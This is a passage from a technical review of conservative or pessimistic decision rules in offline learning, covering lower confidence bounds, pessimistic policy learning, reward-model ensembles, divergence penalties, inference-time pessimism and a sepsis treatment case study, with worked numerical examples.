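In the example with 500 patients, the standard error was 0.03 at a propensity of 0.5 and 0.22 at 0.01. Suppose the best rule has the higher propensity and another rule has the lower one, with margins of two standard errors, or 0.06 and 0.44. Choosing the rule with the highest lower confidence bound then loses at most 0.12 compared with the best rule. If choosing the highest estimate selects the other rule, the loss is at most 0.50, and this limit rises as that rule's propensity falls. The conservative limit stays at 0.12 however many poorly covered rules there are, provided the margins remain valid for all of them.

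So the guarantee now needs overlap only for the options that the best rule chooses, rather than for every option that might be chosen. Nobody has to know beforehand which rule is best.

The best rule may itself be poorly covered. The three lines also work with any other rule π in place of π\*, which gives

loss ≤ [Q\*(π\*) − Q\*(π)] + 2b(π) for every π.

If the best rule is worth 0.70 with a margin of 0.20, and another is worth 0.68 with a margin of 0.02, the conservative choice loses at most the 0.02 difference in value plus twice the second rule's margin, or 0.06. But if every well-covered rule is poor, the guarantee is weak. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reach a similar result for series of decisions in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. In certain settings, their conservative method finds approximately the best policy within the states and actions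 that the data explored. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) applies the argument to reward learning, with a penalty that grows as coverage worsens. Its bound guarantees nothing when the measure of poor coverage is infinite.

### What a margin costs

The next table uses the ten-option example again. Nine well-covered options are worth 0 and have an error SD of 0.1. The one sparse option has an error SD of 1 and is worth either −0.5 (bad) or +0.5 (good). The average loss is how much less the chosen option is worth than the best option, on average.

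| Margin | Sparse option chosen if bad | Average loss | Sparse option chosen if good | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add two SDs | 88% | 0.44 | 98% | 0.01 |
| none | 26% | 0.13 | 64% | 0.18 |
| subtract one SD | 6% | 0.03 | 29% | 0.35 |
| subtract two SDs | under 1% | under 0.01 | 7% | 0.46 |

Subtracting two SDs almost eliminates the bad choice, but an option with sparse data that is better than all the others is then chosen only 7 per cent of the time.

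The best margin depends on how often sparse options are good. Of the four in the table, subtracting two SDs has the lowest average loss if the sparse option is good less than about 20 per cent of the time. Subtracting one SD is best between 20 and 36 per cent, and using no margin is best between 36 and 64 per cent. Above 64 per cent, adding a margin is best. Unlike shrinkage, a lower confidence bound doesn't require an explicit prior, but choosing the margin involves much the same judgement as choosing a prior.

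Buckman and colleagues give an example that strongly favours pessimism. One of 1,000 actions succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. The other 999 succeed 1 per cent of the time and have one trial each. About ten of these will have succeeded in their only trial, giving them an estimated success rate of 100 per cent, while the best action will almost certainly have failed at least once. Choosing the highest estimate therefore nearly always selects a bad action, whereas choosing the highest lower confidence bound nearly always selects the good one, because a single success is weak evidence.

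They argue that real problems usually resemble this one, with many bad policies, few good ones, and hardly any data on most of them. This is plausible for a robot that must choose among millions of movements, but less so for a doctor choosing between three approved drugs.

The penalty must also differ between options, since subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves their order unchanged. Buckman and colleagues scale the penalty by a factor α between 0 (none) and 1 (full), and say that the best value generally lies in between. Their bound on the loss is always lowest at α = 1, but it describes the worst case. A smaller penalty can do better in a typical case, as the ten options show.

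### Pessimistic policy learning

*Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) turns the three-line argument into a method for single decisions with outcomes between 0 and 1. The method assumes the propensities are known, as they are when a program or experimenter chose the options at random and logged the probabilities.

The method first estimates the value of each candidate rule. For every record with situation x, option a and outcome y, it takes a model's prediction for the option that the rule would choose. If the logging policy chose the same option, it adds a weighted correction:

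Q(x,π(x)) + (y − Q(x,π(x))) / p(π(x)|x).

Suppose the model predicts a recovery rate of 0.6 for an option with a propensity of 0.1. A patient who took another option contributes 0.6 to the average. A patient who took this option contributes 4.6 if they recovered and −5.4 if they did not. The average over all T records is correct in expectation even if the model is wrong, but small propensities make it very noisy.

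The margin is b(π) = β × V(π), where V(π) measures this noise. V is the largest of three quantities calculated from the propensities and the recorded choices. The main one is

(1/T) × √(sum over records of 1/p(π(x)|x)).

When the rule's choices all have propensity p, this term equals 1/√(pT), where T is the number of records. With 10,000 records, it is 0.014 for a propensity of 0.5 and 0.10 for a propensity of 0.01. Another of the three terms depends on how often the logging policy actually took the rule's option, and the last is usually a smaller correction.

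The factor β makes the margin large enough for all candidate rules at once. It grows roughly with the square root of the Natarajan dimension d, which measures how flexible the set of rules is. To define d, pick some situations and two different options for each. d is the largest number of situations for which, with suitable options, every combination of choices is made by some rule in the set. If the rules treat everyone above a certain age and differ only in that age, d is 1.

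With high probability, the chosen rule loses at most 2βV(π\*). If the best rule's choices always have a propensity of at least C, the loss shrinks in proportion to

√(d / (CT)),

apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for plain maximisation have the same form, but with the smallest propensity of any option in place of C. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can have a worst-case expected loss below 0.12 × √(d/(CT)) on problems where the best rule has this much overlap.

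These results describe how the loss changes with the data, but the proven limits are very loose. With two options, d = 1, 10,000 records and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires a β of about 57. If the best rule's choices have a propensity of 0.5, the limit on the loss is 1.6, although no loss can exceed 1. It would take about 3.6 million records to bring the limit down to 0.1. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used much smaller margins than those in the proof, with β from 0.1 to 15, and proposed choosing β by cross-validation, which tests each value on records held out of training.

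Its simulations still agree with the theory. In one, the logging policy took the best of five options 90 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent. The plain maximiser often missed the best option, and a reasonably large penalty corrected this. In another, the logging policy took the second-best option 80 per cent of the time and the best 10 per cent. Both methods missed the best option, but the penalised one could still find the second-best, which was nearly as good. The two methods performed about equally when all five options had equal coverage.

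Further simulations had ten options and varied which of them the data covered. When good and bad options were alternately well covered, a small penalty improved results and a large one worsened them. When the data rarely included the good options, both methods did poorly. The researchers also turned 33 real classification datasets into decision problems. The penalised method did better on many of them, mainly where coverage was uneven.

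Pessimistic policy learning also works when the propensities change during data collection. Many online systems use algorithms that try an option less often once it starts to look bad. An option's propensity may then fall towards zero, which breaks the usual overlap assumption. The method still works as long as the options the best rule chooses stay in regular use.

### Goals other than the average

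A doctor may prefer a treatment with slightly worse average results if it leads to fewer very bad outcomes. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends the method to such goals. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome within a chosen tail of the distribution. Others combine the mean with the variance or weight outcomes exponentially.

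For each rule, they estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and can calculate any of these measures from it. If, for every threshold, the estimated share of outcomes below it is within R(π) of the true share, the measure is off by at most L × R(π), where L depends on the measure. By the three-line argument, the loss is then at most 2L × R(π\*).

According to Wan and colleagues, these goals are no harder statistically than the average, because the loss shrinks with the number of records at the same rate. But the constant L in the limit on the loss can be much larger. For outcomes between 0 and D, L is D for the average but 10D for the average within a tail that contains 10 per cent of outcomes, which makes the limit ten times as high.

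Wan and colleagues also criticise how Jin and colleagues' method handles missing overlap. Jin and colleagues give a rule a value of minus infinity if its choice has a propensity of zero for even one patient in the data. Wan and colleagues instead add the share of such patients to R(π), so a rule that lacks support for 1 per cent of patients has only 0.01 added. Their method can therefore choose sensibly even if no rule has full overlap. They still assume that propensities are known, and their guarantee covers these risk measures only if outcomes have fixed limits.

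### Is pessimism optimal?

The guarantee of 2b(π\*) does not show that pessimism is better than every alternative. Xiao and colleagues compare rules that choose the option with the highest value of

estimate + α/√nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of records of option i. A negative α gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the plain maximiser, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that prefers uncertain options. They prove that all of these are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, provided α isn't too large in either direction. This means that no method can have a much smaller worst-case loss. For all of them, the limit on the worst-case loss depends on the number of records of the least-tried option.

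With the ten options, optimism and pessimism are about equally bad in the worst case. Adding two SDs to each prediction loses 0.44 on average when the option with sparse data is bad, and subtracting two SDs loses 0.46 when it is good.

This does not contradict Jin and colleagues, whose optimality result covers only problems in which the best rule has at least a minimum propensity. That condition excludes the cases in which pessimism does worst. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records of each option and allow the option with the fewest records to be the best. The disagreement is therefore about which problems a method should be designed for, and mathematics alone cannot settle it.

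Xiao and colleagues prove that no method comes close to the best possible result on every problem. For any method, there are problems on which it loses arbitrarily many times more than a method better suited to them.

Xiao and colleagues offer a criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the loss on each problem by the error in estimating the best option's value when one already knows which option is best. By this measure, choosing by the lower confidence bound is nearly optimal, while plain and optimistic selection can be arbitrarily worse. But the criterion discounts large losses when the best option has few records, which is when pessimism tends to fail. They therefore present it as a characterisation of pessimism, not as proof that everyone should adopt it.

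Their argument from frequency is more practical. Suppose m of k options, picked at random, have plentiful data and the others have one record each. The pessimistic rule then has a lower limit on its loss than the optimistic one with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

With ten options, five of them well covered, this is 99.6 per cent. Pessimism needs only one good option with plenty of data, whereas optimism needs plenty of data on all the bad ones. Simulations of actual losses supported this. With two options, each approach was better on half of the problems, but as the number of options grew, pessimism became the best on nearly all of them.

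This calculation assumes that coverage is unrelated to quality. Pessimism looks even better when good options are tried more often, as when competent doctors use good treatments more than bad ones. However, in simulations with 100 options, the optimistic rule did best when the data contained few trials of the best options and covered the rest evenly.

### Minimax regret

Choosing by a lower confidence bound guards against the worst plausible outcome of each option. Minimax regret instead minimises the most one could lose by not having chosen the best option. *A Tale of Two Cities* (2024), on pricing from past sales data, cites a 2007 paper by Manski that applies this standard to treatment choice when outcome data are missing.

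Suppose a standard treatment has a known recovery rate of 0.40 and nobody has tried the alternative, whose rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A pessimist would keep the standard treatment because the alternative might never work. Someone using minimax regret would switch, because keeping the standard treatment could mean missing a recovery rate up to 0.60 higher, while switching could lower the rate by at most 0.40. If the standard treatment's rate were 0.60, both would keep it.

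When the clinic can divide its patients, the minimax-regret choice is to use both treatments. With a standard rate of 0.60, giving the alternative to 40 per cent of patients limits regret to 0.24 per patient, whether the alternative has a rate of 0 or 1. Dividing patients also produces data on the alternative.

In the ten-option example, the largest average loss in the table is 0.18 without a margin and 0.46 after subtracting two SDs. Minimax regret would therefore lead to something close to plain maximisation if these were the only two possibilities, partly because it doesn't account for how likely each possibility is. If 95 per cent of sparse options are bad, giving the other 5 per cent equal weight will lead to many bad choices.

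### Entrenching past practice

A conservative rule tends to repeat whatever the logging policy did often. Suppose a new drug has a true recovery rate of 70 per cent in both younger and older patients, and the usual treatment, for which there is ample data, has a rate of 60 per cent. The records include 1,000 younger patients who took the drug but only ten older ones, and exactly 70 per cent of each group recovered. Subtracting one standard error from the observed rate gives 0.69 for the younger patients and 0.56 for the older ones. Doctors who follow the rule will therefore give the drug only to younger patients, although it works equally well in both groups, and will never collect the missing data on older patients.

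Buckman and colleagues acknowledge that pessimistic algorithms imitate the data when other actions are uncertain. They tested neural networks on four simple video games. In one of these, Freeway, their pessimistic method hardly improved on imitation, while plain maximisation was nearly optimal for some datasets with a moderate amount of random play.

Still, pessimism can do better than imitation. If a dataset contains a few games by an expert and many by a random player, imitation will mostly copy the random player. A method whose margins reflect the amount of data can use the random games to rule out bad actions and still play like the expert. It also improves with more data, because its margins shrink. But Buckman and colleagues show that a method may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data, if its penalty for departing from the logging policy stays the same size as data are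 added.

### Where the margin comes from

The proof assumes that b(π) is a valid limit on the error for all rules at the same time. For k options with independent records, Xiao and colleagues use a margin of

√(2 ln(k/δ))

standard errors, where δ is the accepted risk that some estimate exceeds its limit. At a risk of 5 per cent, this is 3.3 standard errors for ten options and 5.8 for a million. Subtracting 3.3 SDs in the ten-option example would reduce the chance of choosing a good sparse option to about 0.5 per cent, so a margin large enough for the proof can be far too cautious in practice.

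A margin that is too small weakens the guarantee gradually. If the chosen rule's error exceeds its margin by c, and the estimate for the best rule is within its own margin, the three lines give

loss ≤ 2b(π\*) + c.

When the margin comes from disagreement between training runs, c can be as large as the error the runs share. In the refugee example, the seed variance is zero, so the margins would also be zero and the conservative rule would send the same people to location A as the plain maximiser.

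A major advantage of pessimistic policy learning is that its margins don't depend on an outcome model. However, they do depend on correct propensities, which doctors' records do not contain. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the analyst's estimate is 0.02, every correction is half as large as it should be, and the margin is also too small. Jin and colleagues expect that extending the method to estimated propensities will be difficult, because rare options provide little data for estimating how rare they are. An unrecorded cause of both the choice and the outcome would also invalidate the margin. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues considered the only theoretically sound uncertainty measure for neural networks to be a trivial one that assumes the largest possible error. Their criticism included ensembles.

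### When it is better to explore

Pessimism is designed for a fixed dataset. If a clinic can safely collect more data, an uncertain option has additional value because trying it may benefit later patients. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) studies a learner that starts with old data and can then try options. Over the whole period, an optimistic rule has the smallest possible worst-case loss, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. A pessimistic rule does worst when the best option has the fewest records, because it may never try that option.

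Suppose the sparse option in the ten-option example has a 10 per cent chance of being worth +0.5 and a 90 per cent chance of being worth −0.5. A clinic that must decide once should avoid it. A clinic that can run a trial first could give the option to 25 patients and adopt it only if their average outcome is above zero. With an outcome SD of 1, that average has a standard error of 0.2, so the clinic would make the wrong choice less than 1 per cent of the time. The 25 patients would lose an average of 0.4 each, or 10 units of outcome in total. Each later patient would gain about 0.047 on average, which would make up for that loss after roughly 210 patients.

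A hospital might reach that number within months for a common illness, but it could take decades for a rare one. The calculation also counts harm to the 25 patients as justified by benefits to others, but medical ethics permits such harm only with consent and within limits. If the bad outcome is death, or if nobody will record the results, the clinic cannot rely on exploration to correct its mistakes.

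## How are conservative objectives built for neural networks, and how well do they work?

A neural network doesn't provide patient counts for calculating a margin, so developers lower its predicted values indirectly. They penalise high predictions during training, compare several models, limit how far choices can depart from past ones, or measure how unfamiliar an option looks.

### Penalties on options outside the records

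Kumar and colleagues introduced conservative Q-learning in 2020 to counter extrapolation error, the unrealistic values that a model gives to unrecorded actions. In its usual version, training minimises the ordinary squared error plus a penalty for each recorded state x:

α × [log Σₐ exp Q(x,a) − average of Q(x,a) over the actions recorded in x].

The logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when the model predicts a much higher value for some action than for the recorded ones. The weight α sets the penalty's strength. At each training step, the penalty lowers an action's value in proportion to its share of the sum, exp Q(x,a) / Σ exp Q, and raises it in proportion to how often the action appears in the records.

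In state 3 of the earlier three-state example, the records contain only the normal finish, whose estimate and target are both 1. The model's estimate for the unrecorded shortcut is 5, which gives the shortcut a 0.98 share of the sum. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, one step lowers the shortcut's estimate from 5 to 4.02 and raises the finish's from 1 to 1.98. In later steps, the squared error pulls the finish's estimate back towards its target. After five steps the finish is at 1.52 and the shortcut at 1.20, so the argmax rule chooses the normal finish. With more training the finish's estimate returns to 1, and the target for continuing in state 2 approaches its correct value of 0.9.

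If the model stores its values in a table, and an action has propensity p and share m, training settles at

Q = average target − α(m/p − 1).

An action with a share of 0.5 and a propensity of 0.01 loses 49α, while one with a share and a propensity of 0.5 loses nothing. The developer does not have to estimate the propensity, because rare actions contribute fewer records to offset the penalty. But the reduction does not depend on the total number of records, so an action that makes up 1 per cent of a million records loses as much as one that makes up 1 per cent of a thousand, unless the developer lowers α as the data grow. The method would also have lowered the shortcut's predicted value if the shortcut had been worth 10.

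In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues applied a similar penalty to design problems. A surrogate cannot sum over 10^70 proteins, so their conservative objective models look for overrated designs during training. They start from recorded designs a and move uphill on the surrogate for some steps, which leads to designs a′ with higher predictions. The penalty is

α × [average of Q(a′) − average of Q(a)].

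Suppose a single number describes each design, the surrogate predicts Q(a) = wa with w = 2, and the recorded design is a = 1. An uphill step of size 0.5 moves the design by 0.5 × 2 = 1, to a′ = 2, where the surrogate predicts 4. The penalty grows by a′ − a = 1 for each unit of w, so with α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one update on the penalty lowers w to 1.9. This reduces the prediction for a′ by 0.2 and the prediction for the recorded design by 0.1. The squared-error term counteracts the reduction at the recorded design. A flexible network can fit the records and still predict less at a′ by bending downwards beyond the data, which a straight line cannot do. The penalty limits overestimates only in the region that the training search reached, so the final search for a design should not go much further.

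### Scores from several models

An ensemble of J models gives J scores R₁ to R_J for each option. Developers can replace their average with a lower value in several ways:

mean − λ × SD, mean − λ × variance, or the minimum.

Suppose five reward models score two answers.

| | Scores | Mean | Mean − SD | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
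| Answer 2 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The mean selects answer 1 because one model rates it very highly, while the three conservative scores select answer 2. With λ = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the variance penalty would be too weak to change the choice. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the means double but the variances quadruple, so a λ that suits one reward model may not suit another. The minimum has no λ, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, it is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with five models and 2.5 with a hundred.

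Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model's judgments of pairs of answers as correct and trained much smaller reward models on them. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the judgments at random to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five models that shared a pretrained network and differed in the fine-tuning seed.

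They then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three ensemble scores led to final answers about 30 per cent better than those chosen with a single model, and about 75 per cent better when the judgments were noisy. As the number of answers grew, true quality never declined with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually declined with the mean when the judgments were noisy.

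Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The conservative scores reduced the decline in true quality, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for departing from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement. When judgments were noisy, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold if training used their mean, but only about 20 per cent if training used the variance penalty.

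This design favours ensembles, because the large reward model is correct by definition and the added errors are random, with no group of raters who consistently prefer long answers, for instance. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. On Reddit summaries, the best-of-n summary chosen by one of their largest reward models beat one from the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. Choosing by the mean score of five models raised this to 87.3 per cent if the models differed in the fine-tuning seed and to 90 per cent if they differed in the pretraining seed.

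They also tried the median, the mean minus one standard deviation and the minimum. The differences were small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Conservative scores did slightly better with the smaller models on Reddit summaries, but overall the minimum did worse than the alternatives. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging and from using more varied models, and little came from scoring conservatively. Afrin and Shihab likewise found that conservative scores gave no detectable gain over the plain average on school mathematics.

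### Limits on departure from a reference

A different approach keeps one reward model and restricts how far the new rule may move from a reference, such as the original language model or the logging policy. If π(a) is the reference's probability of option a and p(a) is the new rule's, the developer maximises

average of Q(a) under p − β × D(p, π),

where D measures the departure. Two common choices are

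KL divergence: Σ p(a) log[p(a)/π(a)], and

chi-squared divergence: ½[Σ p(a)²/π(a) − 1].

KL divergence leads to probabilities proportional to π(a) exp(Q(a)/β). Chi-squared divergence leads to

p(a) = π(a) × max(0, (Q(a) − c)/β),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high score therefore multiplies an option's probability exponentially under KL divergence but only linearly under chi-squared divergence.

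Suppose a language model gives three answers, one of which is rare and badly overrated.

| Answer | Score | True value | Reference | Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| good | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| overrated | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| average true value | | | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

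For the chi-squared column, the average score is 0.523, so c = 0.523 − 0.1 = 0.423, and the overrated answer's probability is 0.01 × (1 − 0.423)/0.1 = 0.058. Because the same β can give the two divergences different strengths, the last column uses the β at which KL divergence favours the good answer over the ordinary one as strongly as chi-squared divergence does. The overrated answer still gets nearly three times as much probability under KL divergence as under chi-squared divergence.

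Chi-squared divergence has a direct connection to the error of a reward model. Let ε² be the squared error averaged over the reference's answers. An average over p is an average over π in which each answer has the weight p(a)/π(a), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under p ≤ √(C × ε²), where C = Σ p(a)²/π(a).

C is the coverage term, and chi-squared divergence equals ½(C − 1), so penalising the divergence also limits the possible overestimate. In the example, ε² is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. For a rule that always returns the overrated answer, C is 1/0.01 = 100 and the limit is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which equals the rule's actual error. For the chi-squared rule, C is 1.56, the limit is 0.12 and the actual overestimate is 0.06.

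Best-of-n also limits how far the distribution of answers can move from the original model's, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for n = 8 and 3.2 for n = 64.

A limit of this kind does not depend on whether a particular unfamiliar answer is good. Eisenstein and colleagues object that the original language model usually did not write the answers used to train the reward model, so staying close to the original model does not guarantee that the scores are accurate. A developer with good evidence for an improvement would also want to depart from the original model.

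### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared formula when a language model answers a prompt, without any retraining. Their algorithm, inference-time pessimism, replaces best-of-n with the following procedure.

1. Draw N answers from the language model and score them.
2. Find the constant c at which the weights w(a) = max(0, (Q(a) − c)/β) average 1 over these answers.
3. Draw further answers one at a time and accept each with probability w(a)/M, where M is the largest weight that any score could produce.
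4. Return the first accepted answer. If the algorithm accepts none of N answers, it returns one more draw.

In the three-answer example, the weights are 0.77, 2.77 and 5.77, so M is 5.77. The algorithm accepts the ordinary answer 13 per cent of the time, the good one 48 per cent and the overrated one always. It needs about six draws on average. Even if it were allowed a million draws, it would still return the overrated answer 6 per cent of the time. Best-of-n returns the overrated answer whenever it appears among the n, which happens 63 per cent of the time with 100 answers and almost always with 1,000.

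Their theorem compares the algorithm with any other way of answering, including the best one. If N is large enough, the loss is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage term of the better way of answering. The βC term is the price of too much caution and ε²/β the price of too little. Setting β = √(ε²/C) balances them and brings the whole limit down to a constant times √(Cε²). Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better result than this, apart from the constant.

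Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corresponding limit for best-of-n is C/N + √(Nε²) when scores lie between 0 and 1. Generating more answers shrinks the first term but increases the second, so quality rises and then falls. Even with the best N, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.01 that is 0.046 instead of 0.01, again ignoring constants. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the new algorithm under a stronger condition, which is that the better way of answering never makes an answer many times more likely than the original model does.

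Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that KL divergence can fail to provide this guarantee whatever the value of β. Simulating the KL version by accepting and rejecting answers can also take about exp(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 for β = 0.1, while the chi-squared version needs a number roughly proportional to 1/β.

The experiments compared inference-time pessimism with best-of-n on mathematics and science questions, using up to 8,192 answers per question. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer when the small language model Phi-3-Mini wrote the answers. Each cell lists inference-time pessimism first and best-of-n second.

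| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other sets. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β in each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than a single answer. They suspect that these tasks suit best-of-n, because answers are either right or wrong, and needing the stronger coverage condition is then no disadvantage.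 They expect larger differences when a grader also judges the reasoning, but did not test this.

### A detector of unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative, because they hold back every unusual answer equally, including good ones. It lowers the score of individual answers instead:

Q(x,a) − λ × u(x,a), where u(x,a) = ‖P(x,a) − T(x,a)‖².

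T is a list of numbers that an inner layer of the reward model computes for the answer, and P is a second, smaller network trained to predict these numbers. P is trained on typical answers from the language model, without labels. It predicts well only for answers similar to those, so a large error u indicates an unfamiliar answer. An exploration method from reinforcement learning uses prediction error the opposite way, giving a bonus for large errors because they indicate something new.

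The researchers rescale Q and u to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a familiar answer has Q = 1.0 and u = −0.5, and an odd one has Q = 2.5 and u = 2.0. Best-of-n picks the odd answer because its Q is higher. With λ = 1, the adjusted score Q − λu is 1.5 for the familiar answer and 0.5 for the odd one, so the choice switches to the familiar answer. The same switch happens for any λ above 0.6.

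The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write up to 512 answers per question and the OASST reward model to score them. The detector was trained only on GSM8K. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them not mathematical. Each cell gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
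| detector alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward score with the detector worked best. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than also taking the score into account, so the reward model made the selection worse there. This is strong evidence that maximising a poor score can do harm, but weaker evidence that the detector can correct a useful one.

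One example suggests that part of the gain comes from catching formatting errors. A long, wrong answer that ignored the required format had one of the highest scores, and the detector moved it almost to the bottom of 1,000 answers. A detector trained on typical answers would flag such an answer whether or not its reasoning was sound.

Accuracy depends on what P is trained to predict. When P had to predict the output of a random network, as in the original exploration method, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. A larger P predicted the reward model's features more accurately but selected worse answers, with accuracy falling from 82.2 to 80.2 per cent in one comparison. According to the paper, a very good predictor is also accurate on unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

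The accompanying theorem shows that the method beats best-of-n in a simple linear model, where the reward model errs only on features unrelated to true quality and the detector can identify those features. The detector would miss an overrated style that is already common among typical answers, however large the error in its score.

### A treatment rule for sepsis

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these constructions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours, the treatment rule chooses one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors, for 25 possible combinations.

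The language model Qwen3-4B learned to imitate doctors' treatment choices from the records of 4,043 intensive-care patients. For any patient, it gives an exact probability for each of the 25 treatments. The rule draws eight candidate treatments from these probabilities and passes them to three numerical networks trained to predict survival.

Each of the three networks produces two estimates of a treatment's long-term value. Averaging each estimate across the networks gives two figures per treatment. The smaller is the conservative value, and the gap between them measures disagreement. The rule removes any of the eight candidates whose gap exceeds the 75th percentile of gaps for recorded treatments, unless all eight exceed it. It then chooses the remaining candidate with the highest conservative value. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the rule removes a candidate with figures of 0.80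 and 0.50, because the gap is 0.30, and keeps one with figures of 0.62 and 0.60, which has a conservative value of 0.60.

To avoid maximising over unrecorded treatments, training replaces the highest estimate in its targets with an upper expectile computed only over recorded treatments. An upper expectile is a kind of average that gives more weight to high values.

Drawing candidate treatments from a language model that imitates doctors limits how far the chosen treatments depart from what doctors do. With eight draws, the treatment that ranks above all others is chosen with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.08 if the model gives it 0.01. But the model also gives some probability to treatments that doctors hardly ever used in similar patients, so a drawn treatment may still have little support in the data.

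Pei and colleagues evaluated the rule on the records of 500 other patients. They scored survival as 1 and death as −1, slightly discounted for length of stay. A doubly robust estimate, which corrects a model's predictions with weighted records, gave 0.88 for the rule and 0.67 for the doctors, a difference of 0.21 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.30). A second estimate, based on predictions alone, gave 0.69 and 0.57.

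The first estimate rests on very few patients. For each decision, it divides the rule's probability of choosing the recorded treatment by the doctors' probability of choosing it, then weights each patient by the product of these ratios over the stay. Test patients averaged nearly ten decisions each, and a ratio of 2 at each of ten decisions gives a weight of 1,024. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500. One patient had two-thirds of the total weight, even though the researchers had capped 47 per cent of the individual ratios.

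Some results of the same method are plainly wrong. It gave −1.5 for choosing treatments at random, although no true value can lie below −1. A network trained to copy the doctors got −0.48, when its value should have been close to theirs. The narrow interval for the main result was calculated with all the fitted models held fixed, so it leaves out the variation from retraining them. The estimate based on predictions avoids the weights but has to extrapolate wherever the rule differs from what the doctors did. The doubly robust estimate starts from the same predictions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

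In the evaluation, models trained on these records predict a benefit, and the selection step produces most of it. The evaluation cannot show whether more patients would survive. Pei and colleagues say that the values are not changes in mortality and that clinical use would require a prospective study. At a second hospital, with 571 patients and locally retrained numerical networks, the estimated gain was 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17.

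### Needs and failures

| Construction | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| penalty on unrecorded options | one training run with a modified objective, a tuned α | rejects good options that the records lack |
| ensemble score | several training runs, a tuned λ unless it uses the minimum | misses errors that all the models share |
| limit on departure | a reference to sample from or its probabilities, a tuned β | repeats the reference's habits, or trusts scores that are wrong even near it |
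| detector of unfamiliar options | typical examples, access to the model's inner layers, a tuned λ | misses familiar options that the model overrates |

None of these methods requires known propensities, so they are easier to use with doctors' records than pessimistic policy learning is. Their guarantees are weaker, however, because the measured disagreement or unfamiliarity may be far smaller than the actual error. Inference-time pessimism has its own proof, but its β depends on an error that developers rarely know.

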